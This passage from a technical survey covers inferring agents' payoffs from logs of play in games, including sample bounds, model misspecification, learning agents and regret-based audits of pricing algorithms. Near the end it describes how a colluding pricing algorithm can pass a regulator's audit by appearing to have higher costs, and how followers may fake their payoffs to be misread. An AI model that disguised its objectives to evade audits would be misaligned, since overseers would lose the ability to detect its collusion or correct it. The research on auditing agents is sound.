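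Liao and colleagues do not say whether the rewards in this game were identified, but their assumptions imply that they were not. They assume that next-state probabilities, like rewards, are weighted sums of the features. These probabilities add up to 1, so some weighted sum of the features equals 1 for every state and every pair of actions. Adding a multiple of that sum to the long-run values shifts them all equally, which leaves the QRE equations unchanged because they contain only differences between actions. The rank condition for a unique answer therefore fails at every step where the assumption holds.

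This ambiguity is harmless, because adding the same amount to every reward at a given step does not change what any player wants to do. It can still produce large errors in the table, because each error combines all entries of the reward. With 100 combinations of state and actions, adding 0.14 to each entry would produce an error of 1.4. The published figures do not separate this harmless error from real mistakes about which outcomes a player prefers. It is also unclear which version Liao and colleagues ran, since they name the maximum-likelihood algorithm but cite the equations of the counting method.

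The error in play, however, was much smaller than the theory for the counting method would suggest. Under that theory, at least 189,000 episodes are needed to guarantee an error of 0.02 in a game of this size, but the simulated error was already 0.007 with 10,000. The guarantee must hold in the worst state and relies on separate counts for each state, whereas the simulated error is an average and the simulation derives all the play at a step from two weights.

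### Sampling any state at will

Freihaut and Ramponi avoid the coverage problem by assuming that the observer can query a simulator. The observer picks a state and a pair of actions, then sees the next state and what the players would do in the state it picked. It samples every combination equally often, including those that would never occur in real play. An auditor with copies of two trained agents and their environment might be able to do this.

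Their analysis of QRE players does not use features, so the observer tries to recover the reward for each pair of actions separately. As in a one-shot game, the row player's choices reveal only each action's average reward against the opponent's policy. To isolate the reward against one column action b, the observer subtracts the contributions of the other actions and divides by ν(b|s), the probability of b in state s. If that probability is 1%, an error of 0.01 in the average becomes an error of 1 in the reward. Freihaut and Ramponi's error-propagation theorem makes this precise: for given estimates of the policies and transitions, the error in r(s, a, b) is at most

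[τ · |log μ(a|s) − log μ̂(a|s)| + γ · (error in expected future value) + R_max · (error in ν)] / (ν(b|s) · ν̂(b|s))

where R_max is the largest possible reward. The three errors in the brackets come from the player's own policy, the transitions and the opponent's policy. The division by two probabilities can magnify all of them enormously.

The number of samples required is then at most of order

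γ² · R_max² · S · m · n / ((1 − γ)⁴ · ε² · π_min⁴)

up to logarithmic factors. Here π_min is the smallest probability of any action in any state, and ε limits what a player could gain in the true game by departing from the policies that the recovered reward produces. The fourth power reflects the division by two action probabilities, since the number of samples grows with the square of the factor by which errors are magnified. Halving π_min therefore multiplies the bound by 16. With four states, five actions per player, γ = 0.9, R_max = 1, ε = 0.1 and π_min = 0.1, it comes to 810 billion samples before constants.

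For pure Nash play, Freihaut and Ramponi's bound is the same except that it omits π_min, and the figure falls to 81 million. Both bounds include the number of joint actions, which grows exponentially with the number of players. With ten players and five actions each, every state has nearly 10 million joint actions.

These are upper bounds for one simple way of sampling, and Freihaut and Ramponi don't prove that other methods need as many samples. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by about 10,000 because of the factor (1 − γ)⁴.

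### What copying the players shows about coverage

Research on imitation learning asks how well a learner can copy players from a log of their actions. The learner need not infer any reward, but the limits on copying also limit what an observer can infer. The usual measure of success is the Nash gap. For a pair of policies in a zero-sum game,

Nash gap(μ, ν) = V(μ*, ν) − V(μ, ν*)

where V is the row player's expected total, μ* is the row player's best reply to ν, and ν* is the column player's best reply to μ. The gap is what the two players could gain between them by each switching while the other stayed put, and it is zero only in a Nash equilibrium. If the attacker and defender in the one-shot game both chose sides by tossing a coin, the attacker would earn 0.75 on average. It could earn 1 by always going left, and the defender could reduce the attacker's earnings to 0.5 by always guarding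 left. The Nash gap is therefore 0.5. (Freihaut and Ramponi's version takes the largest gain of any one player, which here is 0.25.)

The simplest way to copy a player is behaviour cloning, in which the learner uses the observed action frequencies in each state and chooses at random in states it has never seen. In a simple version of the three-state game, player 1 has two actions in the third state, worth 1 and −3 whatever player 2 does. The real player 1 would always take the good action, so player 2 stays away. A clone has never seen the third state, so it would choose at random there and earn −1 on average. The clone earns as much as the original while player 2 keeps to its usual choice, but player 2 can gain 1 on average by entering the third state.

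This is the difference between value and regret, which Tang and colleagues (2024) summarise in the title of their paper on multi-agent imitation learning as "value is easy, regret is hard". *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) credits them with showing that deviations into states outside the data can cause regret that grows in proportion to the length of the game. Tang and colleagues' guarantee for behaviour cloning assumes that the original players visit every state with some minimum probability, which is similar to the assumption Liao and colleagues make.

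*Learning Equilibria from Data* replaces this assumption with a weaker one, which concerns only the states that a player could profitably steer towards. For each player's best reply to the clone, take the ratio between how often that reply would visit a state and how often the log does. The largest ratio over all states, added up for the two players, is the concentrability coefficient, here written K. If a best reply would spend half its time in a state that makes up 1% of the log, the ratio is 50. If the log never visits the state, the ratio is infinite. With N episodes, the Nash gap of the clone is at most

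K · 8/(1 − γ)² · √(S · max(m, n) · log²(2S/δ) / N)

with probability at least 1 − δ. A tenfold increase in K therefore calls for a hundred times as many episodes. The constants are large, as usual. With four states, five actions, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the bound needs about 1.3 billion episodes to guarantee a gap of 1 even at K = 2, the lowest possible value.

No method of learning from the log can remove the dependence on coverage. Freihaut and colleagues prove that for any method that learns from a fixed log, there is a game in which the Nash gap stays constant however much data the method has, even if it knows exactly how actions move the game between states. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* extends the result to the three-state game, where the log covers every state that a rational opponent would enter against the real player 1. This coverage is not enough, because an opponent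 might enter the third state against the copy, even though entering it against the real player 1 would be a mistake. The log must cover what opponents would do against any policy that the learner might end up with. Otherwise, the expected Nash gap can be at least (H − 1)/60 even with unlimited data. For a game of 61 steps with rewards between −1 and 1, this lower bound is 1.

An observer cannot avoid these limits by inferring the reward first. If an observer who knew the transitions could also recover the reward accurately from such a log, they could use it to compute an equilibrium with a small Nash gap. The proofs show that this is impossible, so no method can recover the reward accurately from such a log without further assumptions, such as features that carry over to unvisited states.

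Recording the rewards in the log would not remove the need for coverage either. In *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, Cui and Du (2022) study learners who try to find an equilibrium from a fixed set of past play with its rewards. They show that the data must cover both the equilibrium and what happens when either player deviates while the other keeps to its equilibrium policy. In single-agent problems, covering an optimal policy is enough. Cui and Du prove that their condition, which they call unilateral concentration, is necessary, and they give an algorithm that succeeds efficiently when it holds.

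Unilateral concentration is a weaker assumption than Liao and colleagues' because it does not require data on states that the game can reach only if both players depart from equilibrium. Rewards in those states do not affect whether the observed play is an equilibrium, but they are still part of the agent's objective. Data that suffice for finding an equilibrium may therefore cover too few states to infer that objective.

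A learner that can question the original players while it explores does not depend on coverage. Freihaut and colleagues propose an algorithm that learns, for each state and step, how one player could steer the game there while the other follows its equilibrium policy. It then asks the original players what they would do in the states it reaches. The algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² questions to reach a Nash gap of ε, which is the best possible dependence on ε. The best earlier result required on the order of 1/ε⁸. For a game with six steps, four states and five actions per player, the new bound is still about 220 billion questions at ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors. But that number is finite, whereas no amount of data is enough when a fixed log omits a crucial state.

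## When the assumed model of the players is wrong

An observer who is wrong about how the players choose can infer the wrong payoffs even from unlimited data. Some of these mistakes are harmless. For instance, if the observer guesses the wrong temperature for both players, the inferred payoffs have the wrong scale but the right proportions. Other mistakes can reverse an agent's apparent preferences in a way the observer cannot detect from the log.

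### Unknown temperature

QRE play depends only on the ratio of payoffs to temperature, so an observer cannot estimate the two separately from a log of play. In the attacker's game, targets worth 20 and 10 at a temperature of 10 produce the same play as targets worth 2 and 1 at a temperature of 1. Each mistake in the first case loses ten times as much payoff, but the players are a tenth as sensitive to the loss.

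Virk and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the observer knows the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), ‖θ‖ = C. Their method has three steps.

1. Solve the QRE equations by least squares as though the temperature were 1. The solution, θ̂₁, is an estimate of θ/τ.
2. Estimate the temperature as τ̂ = C/‖θ̂₁‖.
3. Multiply to get the weights, θ̂ = τ̂ · θ̂₁.

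For example, at an assumed temperature of 1, one log of 1,000 rounds from the attacker's game gave weights of 2.00 and 0.99, a vector of length 2.23. An observer who believed the true length was 1 would report a temperature of 0.45 and weights of 0.90 and 0.44.

The method identifies both the weights and the temperature if and only if the matrix X of averaged feature differences has rank d and at least one player does not choose uniformly at random. If both chose uniformly, every log-ratio would be zero and only zero weights would fit, which contradicts the assumed length of the weights. The rank condition is also required when the temperature is known. The errors in the estimated temperature and weights both shrink in proportion to 1/√N. In a simulated Markov game with eight states, the method recovered rewards almost as accurately when it estimated the transitions from the log as when it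 was given them.

Virk and colleagues compared their method with one that takes the temperature as given. The simulated games had ten actions per player, five features, weights of length 1 and a true temperature of 2. Each log had 10,000 rounds, and the errors are averages over 50 trials.

| What the observer assumes | Error in the weights |
|---|---|
| Length of the weights is 1 (correct) | 0.124 |
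| Temperature is 2 (correct) | 0.140 |
| Temperature is 1 | 0.503 |
| Temperature is 4 | 1.045 |

Almost all of the error in the last two rows is error in scale. Assuming half the true temperature halves every weight, which alone produces an error of 0.5, and assuming twice the true temperature produces an error of 1. The method does slightly better without the temperature than the other method does with it, because knowing the length removes the error in one of the five dimensions. If sampling error is spread evenly across the dimensions, the error should fall from 0.140 to 0.140 × √(4/5), or 0.125, which almost exactly matches the observed error.

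The observer has therefore replaced one piece of outside knowledge with another, the length of the weight vector. If the assumed length is ten times too large, the estimated weights and temperature are also ten times too large. Virk and colleagues varied the assumed length from a tenth of the true value to ten times it, and the estimated ratios between the weights stayed about equally accurate. An observer can therefore learn from the log that the left target is worth twice as much as the right, but not how much either is worth. Knowing the absolute value of a single outcome would also fix the scale, and an observer is probably more likely to know that than the length of a weight vector.

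The method also assumes that both players have the same temperature, and this assumption matters much more than the length. Suppose the targets are worth 2 and 1 and the attacker's temperature is 1, but the defender's is 4. The attacker then goes left 59% of the time and the defender guards left 55% of the time. An observer who assumes a temperature of 1 for both will infer that the targets are worth −0.31 and −0.91, which would mean that the attacker prefers to be blocked. Rescaling these weights to the correct length would not change their signs.

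In a larger game, the observer could estimate a separate temperature for each player, since this adds only one unknown. A 10×10 game with five features would then have 18 equations for six unknowns. The attacker's game has two equations for three unknowns, so the observer could not correct the mistake or even notice it.

### Noise that can explain anything

In the general form of the QRE, each player adds a random error to the average payoff of each action and picks the action with the highest total. The logit formula is a special case that follows if the errors are independent draws from the extreme-value distribution. Few observers would have reason to believe that the errors follow exactly that distribution.

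*On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortacsu and Kosenok, 2008) shows that if players' errors in judging payoffs can follow any distribution, quantal response equilibrium can explain any behaviour in which every action has a positive probability, whatever the payoffs. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) gives a simple example in which one action is worth 1 and another is worth 2. The player judges the better action correctly but overestimates the worse one by 2 in 90% of rounds and underestimates it by 18 in the other 10%. These errors average zero, but the player chooses the worse action 90% of the time.

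The errors in this example are independent but have different distributions. Haile and colleagues show that errors with identical distributions can also fit any behaviour if they can be correlated. They point out that a log from a single game then contains no information about the payoffs. This is worse than partial identification under Nash play, which at least implies some equations or inequalities.

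Goeree and colleagues, responding to an early draft of that paper, replace the unrestricted errors with four conditions on behaviour. Every action must have a positive probability, probabilities must change smoothly with payoffs, an action must become more likely when its own payoff rises, and better actions must be more likely than worse ones. In one version of matching pennies, the row player earns 9 if the outcome is up and left, and otherwise each player wins or loses 1. The conditions then require the row player to choose up at least half the time and the column player to choose left between 1/6 and 1/2 of the time. Only 16.7% of possible strategy pairs meet both requirements, so observed play in this game could easily contradict the theory.

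However, that test requires knowing the payoffs, as an experimenter does. An observer inferring the payoffs can choose ones that make the more frequent actions better, which satisfies the conditions whatever the players do. The model is testable only if the observer restricts both the noise and the payoffs.

The form of the noise also affects what the observer can learn about the stakes. Goeree and colleagues discuss R. Duncan Luce's rule, in which the probability of an action is proportional to its payoff raised to the power 1/μ, where μ measures the noise. Doubling every payoff has no effect on play under this rule, so even an observer who knew μ could not tell how much was at stake. With logit noise, an observer who knows the temperature can infer the stakes, but only because the logit formula makes play depend on the size of the payoffs. In laboratory experiments where the stakes ranged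 from a few dollars to several hundred, Luce's rule fitted people's choices better than the logit formula did.

### Testing the fit

Assuming logit noise and a short list of features makes the model testable. A 10×10 game with five features gives 13 more equations than unknowns, even if the temperature is unknown, because the unknowns are then the five ratios θ/τ. As the log of play grows, the error left after a least-squares fit shrinks towards zero if the model is right, but usually settles at a positive level if it is wrong.

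A well-trained agent might follow the logit formula with a temperature of 0.2 but pick an action at random in 5% of rounds, as some training methods make agents do. Suppose that, against its usual opponent, it has one good action and two bad ones, which earn 1 less and 3 less. The random choices change no action's probability by more than 3.3 percentage points. But the observer's equations use the logarithms of these probabilities, which are sensitive to small changes in the probability of rare actions. An observer who does not know about the random choices will infer that the bad actions earn 0.75 less and 0.81 less. The second bad action's shortfall is three times the first's, but the observer will infer that it is only 9% larger.

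If the two bad actions have separate features, the observer can fit these figures perfectly and will not notice anything wrong. But if the features imply that the second bad action lowers the payoff three times as much as the first, the observer has only one weight to fit two equations, and no value satisfies both. The observer can then tell that something is wrong, but not whether the fault lies with the features, the noise or the assumption of equilibrium.

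The logit model often seems to fail such tests in laboratory experiments. Haile and colleagues cite experiments on asymmetric 2×2 games in which a single temperature for both players did not fit the data. They also note that most studies estimate a new temperature for each version of a game, and that a fixed noise distribution predicts poorly across games. The subjects were people, so the model may fit trained agents better or worse.

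An observer can test for quantal response equilibrium (QRE) without assuming logit noise by comparing play in several games. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2019) develops such a test and applies it to laboratory data. The test assumes that a player's noise has the same distribution in every game. To compare two games, the observer multiplies the change in each action's average payoff by the change in that action's probability, then adds up the results. In a QRE the total cannot be negative, so players must on the whole shift towards actions that have become more attractive.

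The same condition can also help infer payoffs. Suppose the attacker faces two defenders, and goes left less often against the one who guards left more often. Since a guarded target earns nothing, the condition reduces to θ₁ + θ₂ ≥ 0. This rules out target values of −2 and −1, whatever the noise distribution. The inequality narrows down the payoffs much less than the logit equations would, but it depends on much weaker assumptions.

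### Separating preferences from irrationality

All of these models assume that the agent is at least trying to get what it values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes an agent as a reward function and a "planner", whatever rule turns the reward into behaviour. It proves that an observer who knows exactly how the agent behaves, and who is free to choose the planner, can fit any reward function to that behaviour. For example, a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour is compatible with every reward function.

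Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation makes matters worse. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair of reward and decision rule. Any pair that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so it cannot be much simpler than a direct description of the behaviour. Some empty explanations come very close to that minimum. For example, the agent might ignore a reward that is zero everywhere, or choose greedily under a reward of 1 for doing whatever it does. A realistic account, with real goals and specific biases, is likely to be longer than either.

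Preferring simpler explanations also cannot settle whether the agent wants something or wants to avoid it. An agent that pursues a reward behaves identically to one that has the opposite reward and works against it, and the second agent's description is hardly any longer. The QRE equations have the same ambiguity because changing the signs of both the weights θ and the temperature τ leaves the ratio θ/τ unchanged. A player with a negative temperature chooses worse actions more often. Virk and colleagues exclude this case by requiring τ to be positive.

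The argument about simplicity is only partly formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. But the ambiguity does not depend on simplicity, and watching the agent in more environments does not remove it, because the reversed agent behaves the same way in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add assumptions about what counts as rational behaviour, and that observation alone cannot supply them. An observer who knows that training reinforced actions that scored well has good reason to assume a positive temperature, but that knowledge comes from outside the log.

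### When a small mistake causes a large error

Most observers are willing to assume that an agent roughly pursues what it values. They then need to know whether a nearly correct model of the agent leads to nearly correct estimates of its payoffs. Two papers on single agents seem to give opposite answers. Their results also matter for games, since a single-agent problem is a game in which the opponent has only one action.

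Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Their measure of the distance between two reward functions is 0 if both rank all policies in the same order and 1 if the orders are exactly opposite. The measure ignores scale, so assuming the wrong temperature causes no error, as their earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already shown. For noisily rational agents, they prove that the observer can tolerate a mistake in the model only if the agent behaves as the model predicts it would with a slightly different reward. For example, the observer can tolerate the mistake if the attacker overvalues the left target by 5% but otherwise plays a QRE.

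Even a small error in the assumed model of a player can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose an agent discounts the future at γ = 0.9, but the observer believes that γ is 0.89. A reward could pay the agent 890 when the alarm goes off and take back 1,000 one round later. The observer values this at 890 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 0, so adding it to the inferred reward does not change the predicted behaviour. To the real agent it is worth 890 − 900 = −10, a loss much larger than the value of the targets. If the observer's error were ten times smaller, amounts ten times larger would have the same effect. Skalse and Abate prove that, however small the error in the discount factor, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one on their scale. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the two rewards, once they are in a standard form.

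A similar problem arises if the observer is slightly wrong about how the environment works. If the agent's reward is 1,000 when the alarm goes off after a blocked attack and −1,000 when it doesn't, an observer who thinks the alarm goes off half the time will calculate an average reward of zero. If the true frequency is 51%, the average is 20 per blocked attack.

Skalse and Abate also show that small errors in the observed behaviour itself can be enough to make the inferred objective wrong. At a temperature of 1, an attacker with target values of 0.02 and 0.01 goes left about 50.1% of the time, and one with values of −0.02 and −0.01 does so about 49.9% of the time. The two attackers have opposite preferences but behave almost identically because the values are so small. The same problem arises in every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including the logit model.

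The more hopeful answer comes from Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too have a negative result, in which a tiny change to the agent's behaviour makes the inferred weights badly wrong, but the change has to target exactly the actions that appear in the log. Under two conditions, they prove that the average squared error in the weights is at most

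(2/c) · KL

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the agent's real choice probabilities are from the assumed ones. An observer who improves the model until the divergence is a quarter of what it was therefore halves the bound on the error in the weights.

One condition is that a single set of weights fits the data best. The other is strong log-concavity, which means that as the weights change, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards by at least some amount c. For a logit player with two actions, a temperature of 1 and one unknown weight equal to the difference between the actions' payoffs, c depends on how large that difference could be. If the difference is at most 1, then 2/c is about 10. If it could be as large as 5, then 2/c is about 300, because a player who already makes the same choice almost every time would barely change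 its behaviour if the difference grew.

Hong and colleagues point out that log-concavity fails if, as a weight rises, an action becomes less attractive and then more attractive again. They found such a case in a small navigation problem and expect such cases to be uncommon. In games they may be quite common, because the opponent reacts. In the attacker's game with a temperature of 1 and a right target worth 1, the attacker goes right 59% of the time if the left target is worth nothing and 48% if it is worth 2. If the left target is worth 10, this rises to 63%, because the defender then guards left almost constantly. An observer can avoid this problem by treating the defender's strategy as given, as the linear QRE equations do.

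Hong and colleagues tested their conclusion on grid navigation and a spacecraft-landing game, using simulated biases and data from ten human players. The error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the model of the player improved. However, each experiment had only one number to infer, such as the location of the landing pad, which left little room for the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate exploit. The guarantee from Hong and colleagues can also be weak. With five actions and rewards of at most 1, mistaking a discount factor of 0.9 for 0.89 gives a bound of 9 on the divergence, before multiplying by 2/c.

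The two results are compatible because they allow different rewards. Skalse and Abate place no limit on the reward, so it can include enormous amounts that cancel out under the observer's model. They accept that a narrower set of rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided it still contains the true one. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits. Skalse and Abate object that this is rarely true, and that weights can be numerically close but describe opposite preferences.

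An observer who knows the features can be in a better position. A departure from the QRE formula then affects the weights in the same way as sampling error in the log-ratios, which the attacker's game magnifies by a factor of at most about six, so the damage is proportionate. This factor grows without limit as the equations approach redundancy, and the pessimistic results then apply. Even when the factor is small, an agent that seems to follow the model closely can have log-ratios far from the formula, as the agent with 5% random choices did.

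Knowing what kind of mistakes an agent makes also helps an observer infer its objective. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which observers inferred rewards much less accurately when they wrongly assumed the agent was noisily rational. Observers who correctly identified the type of bias, such as short-sightedness, often did much better, even with the wrong value for its strength.

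### Players who misjudge each other

An equilibrium also requires the players to understand each other's objectives. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) describes two cars in adjacent lanes, each wrong about which lane the other wants. Both drive too cautiously, and neither reaches the lane it wants. An observer who assumes that they know each other's objectives may conclude that both want to stay where they are.

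The same thing can happen in the attacker's game. Suppose the left target is worth 2 to the attacker and the right target 1, but the defender believes the reverse. Each player computes the QRE of the game it thinks it is playing, with a temperature of 1, and plays its own part. The attacker goes left 52% of the time, and the defender guards left only 36% of the time. An observer who assumes that both players know the payoffs will infer that the left target is worth 2.1 and the right 3.5. These values fit the play perfectly, but they wrongly imply that the attacker prefers the right target.

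If the players kept watching each other, the defender would presumably notice its mistake and change its strategy, but then the log would no longer come from a single pair of strategies.

Khan and colleagues call the usual approach level-1 inference. In their level-2 version, the observer infers each agent's objective and what that agent believes about the others' objectives. For games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, they prove a lower bound on level-1 inference's error in fitting the observed play. The bound depends on how much the agents' beliefs about the game differ. It does not apply to the attacker's game, where the wrong payoffs fit perfectly, because it covers only games in which the observed actions provide more constraints than there are unknown objectives.

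With ten agents, level-2 inference requires the observer to infer 100 objectives instead of ten. The fitting problem is non-convex even in these simple games, so a search may stop at a local optimum. The observer also cannot use the log to infer a belief that does not affect what an agent does. In the attacker's game, the observer would have only two equations for four unknowns, which are the two real target values and the defender's belief about each.

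## Players that are still learning or that disguise their payoffs

The sample bounds for equilibrium play, such as those of Barbara and colleagues, rest on the assumption that every round is an independent draw from one fixed pair of strategies. If an agent is still learning, its action frequencies are averages over changing strategies and can be badly misleading.

Suppose the targets in the attacker's game are worth 2 and 1 and the temperature is 1. For the first half of the log, the defender has learned nothing and guards each side equally often. It then switches to its QRE strategy. The attacker always responds to the defender's current strategy according to the logit formula.

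| | Attacker goes left | Defender guards left |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 62.2% | 50.0% |
| Second half | 52.2% | 63.8% |
| Whole log | 57.2% | 56.9% |

An observer who puts the frequencies from the whole log into the QRE equations will infer that the left target is worth 0.24 and the right one −0.33. The observer would infer the same values from a log ten times as long with the same two phases in the same proportions.

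Successive actions may also depend on one another, in which case a log contains less information than one with the same number of independent actions. If an agent repeats its last action 90% of the time and otherwise draws a new one from a fixed strategy, 1,000 rounds give about as accurate an estimate of that strategy as 53 independent rounds would.

But an observer who knows when the defender changed can learn more from this log than from equilibrium play. The attacker's choices in the first half imply that left is worth 1 more than right. Its choices in the second half give a second equation, and solving the two yields the correct values, 2 for left and 1 for right. The observer does not need to assume anything about how the defender chooses, because the attacker has in effect faced two different opponents.

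### Modelling how the players learn

*DIML* (An and Du, 2026) uses this kind of information to infer the rule that turns everyone's actions into payoffs. It assumes that each agent keeps a score for each of its actions and, after every round, moves each score part of the way towards what that action would have earned against the others' latest actions. The agent is then assumed to choose its next action by applying the logit formula to the scores, with occasional random exploration. The observer proposes a payoff rule, works out how agents learning under it would have behaved, and adjusts the rule to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

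An and Du analyse a simpler model to show what such data can identify. In this model, each agent responds directly to the others' actions, with a known temperature. An agent's choices reveal the payoff differences between its own actions for each combination of the others' actions. In a 10×10 game, that is 90 differences for the row player, whereas its play in a fixed QRE gives only nine equations. Any part of the payoff that depends only on the others' actions remains hidden, as it does in equilibrium play.

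The method recovered payoff differences well in simulations, including games with up to 300 agents. But when An and Du gave it incorrect learning parameters, such as the wrong temperature, it did much worse, particularly at predicting how the agents would behave if they learned differently. Their proof that the estimates approach the truth assumes independent observations, which learning agents do not produce, and they give no error bound for a finite log. The method replaces the assumption of equilibrium with an assumption about how the agents learn, which an observer may know even less about.

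### Assuming only low regret

A weaker assumption is that the agent learns well enough to have little regret over the whole log, compared with the best fixed action. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, use this assumption to infer how much advertisers value a click in search auctions. Advertisers bid for positions beside the search results, and a higher bid brings more clicks at a higher cost. The observer knows the auction rules and everyone's bids, and can therefore calculate the clicks and cost that any other bid would have brought. Only the advertiser's value per click, v, is unknown.

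For an alternative bid b′, let ΔP(b′) be the change in average clicks that the advertiser would have got by bidding b′ throughout, and ΔC(b′) the change in average cost. The advertiser's regret is at most ε if

v · ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε for every b′

Suppose a higher bid would have brought an advertiser 0.02 more clicks per auction and cost 0.024 more. An advertiser with no regret must value a click at no more than 1.20. If a lower bid would have lost 0.03 clicks and saved 0.024, the advertiser must also value a click at no less than 0.80. Allowing a regret of 0.003 per auction widens the range to 0.70–1.35. Comparisons with other bids may narrow it. If no value satisfies all the inequalities, the advertiser's regret must be larger than the amount allowed.

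Nekipelov and colleagues call the set of all pairs (v, ε) that satisfy these inequalities the rationalizable set. It is convex, since each alternative bid contributes one linear inequality. With N sampled auctions, the Hausdorff distance between the estimated set and the true one is at most of order

(log N / N)^(γ/(2γ+1))

where γ measures how smoothly costs change with clicks. In the basic case γ is 1 and the exponent is 1/3, so cutting the error to a tenth takes roughly a thousand times as many auctions. At the usual 1/√N rate it would take a hundred times as many. For smoother auctions the exponent approaches 1/2.

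This bound holds even if the advertiser changes its strategy, as long as its value stays the same throughout. Regret is a property of the bids the advertiser made, however it chose them, and the sampling error comes from using only some of the auctions to calculate what other bids would have achieved.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from nine Bing advertising accounts that changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour. For each listing (a keyword paired with an ad), they chose the value that minimized regret relative to what the best fixed bid would have earned. In a typical account, this relative regret was almost zero for about 30% of listings and spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40% for the rest, which suggests that many advertisers were still learning. Average bids were about 60% of the inferred values.

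That figure depends on the rule for choosing values, which picks the value that makes each advertiser look as competent as the data allow. If an advertiser bid too little out of caution, the rule would tend to attribute the low bids to a low value instead of a mistake. The data did not include the advertisers' true values to check against.

The method also works unusually well in auctions because clicks cost money, which fixes the scale of the payoff and leaves only one unknown. In the attacker's game, low regret alone cannot exclude target values of zero. A limit on regret that is too strict can also exclude the true values. The attacker in the two-phase log has a regret of about 0.12 per round at its true target values, because its temperature of 1 leads it to make many choices that lower its payoff. An observer who allowed a regret of only 0.05 would rule those values out.

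### Auditing pricing algorithms

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, turn the same idea into a test of whether a seller's pricing algorithm is competing. A seller with cost c who posts price p earns (p − c) · x(p), where x(p) is the demand at that price. The regulator knows only a range of plausible values for c, so it calculates the seller's regret at each cost in the range. The seller passes if its regret is low enough for at least one of them. The test relies on a colluding seller having regret because it keeps its price above the one that would earn it the most given its rivals' prices.

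The test uses calibrated regret, which counts what a seller would gain by replacing one of its prices with another every time it charged that price. Ordinary regret is too lenient because it counts only the gain from charging a single price throughout. In one example, sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 would charge about 0.50 and 0.55 in equilibrium, but both agree to charge 0.66. The first seller can recognise buyers who place a low value on both goods, and charges them 0.30 instead. No single price would earn it more than this combination, so it has no ordinary regret. But it would earn more by charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66, and calibrated regret counts that gain.

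For every round, the auditor must observe the price, the demand at that price, and the probabilities from which the algorithm drew the price. It doesn't need the source code or the rivals' prices. To estimate demand at prices the seller didn't post in a given round, the auditor divides each observed demand by the probability of the posted price. If a price with a 2% probability sells 0.4 units, the auditor records 20 units for that price, and zero for it in every round when the seller posts a different price. These estimates are right on average but vary widely when the probability is small.

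The test therefore depends on the seller varying its prices. Let k be the number of possible prices, p̄ the highest price, r the target regret and π the smallest probability of any price in any round. Hartline and colleagues show that the following number of rounds is enough:

2 · log(2k²/δ) · (k · p̄ / r)² · (1/π + 1)²

A seller whose true regret is at most r then passes with probability at least 1 − δ, and a seller whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost fails with probability at least 1 − δ. An algorithm that varies its prices too little can pick a price at random in some rounds, but this can raise its regret by up to kπ when the highest price is 1. The table shows both effects for ten prices, r = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

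| Least probability of each price (π) | Most that random pricing adds to regret | Rounds that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 7.3 billion |
| 1% | 0.1 | 170 billion |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 17 trillion |

In the first two rows, the random prices alone could push a competitive seller far above the target. These are upper bounds, and a real audit might need much less data. Still, pricing well conflicts with being easy to audit.

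*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) no longer requires the seller to use every price. For a price with zero probability, the auditor assumes the highest demand compatible with the data. Since demand does not rise with price, this is the demand at the next lower price the seller uses, or the maximum possible demand if there is none. A seller can therefore avoid some prices, but the auditor will assume they would have been as profitable as the data allow. The paper proves that any audit that reliably catches high regret must be at least this pessimistic. The sample bound has the same form, but π is now the smallest probability among the prices in use.

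They also consider logs that omit the probabilities, so the auditor has to estimate them by counting prices in short windows. This works if the algorithm changes slowly. For example, with ten prices, a million rounds, and no probability changing by more than one millionth per round, there is a 95% chance that all the estimates in every round are within 4.3 percentage points of the true probabilities. Even at that rate, the algorithm's strategy could change completely over the million rounds.

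A colluding seller can look like a competitive seller with higher costs. Hartline and colleagues simulated two sellers with true costs of 0.1 and 0.2 that set prices using Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning. After a million rounds, the algorithms usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 when calculated with its true cost of 0.1, but only 0.003 with an assumed cost of 0.3. An auditor using a threshold of 0.006 would therefore fail the seller if they knew its true cost, but pass it if they considered a cost of 0.3 plausible.

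More data would not show which cost is right. Against a rival who charges 0.65, a price of 0.60 is the best choice for a seller with a cost of about 0.26, so a competitive seller with that cost could produce the same record. The simulation involved no deliberate deception, since both algorithms used their true costs. A seller could also imitate higher costs on purpose, and the 2024 paper acknowledges that a regulator who does not know the true cost could not detect this.

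### Players who gain from being misread

Research on Stackelberg games shows how much a player can gain from such imitation. In these games one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees it and responds. A leader who does not know the follower's payoffs can try several strategies, infer the payoffs from the responses, and then commit to the one that seems best. A follower who understands this may prefer to respond as though its payoffs were different.

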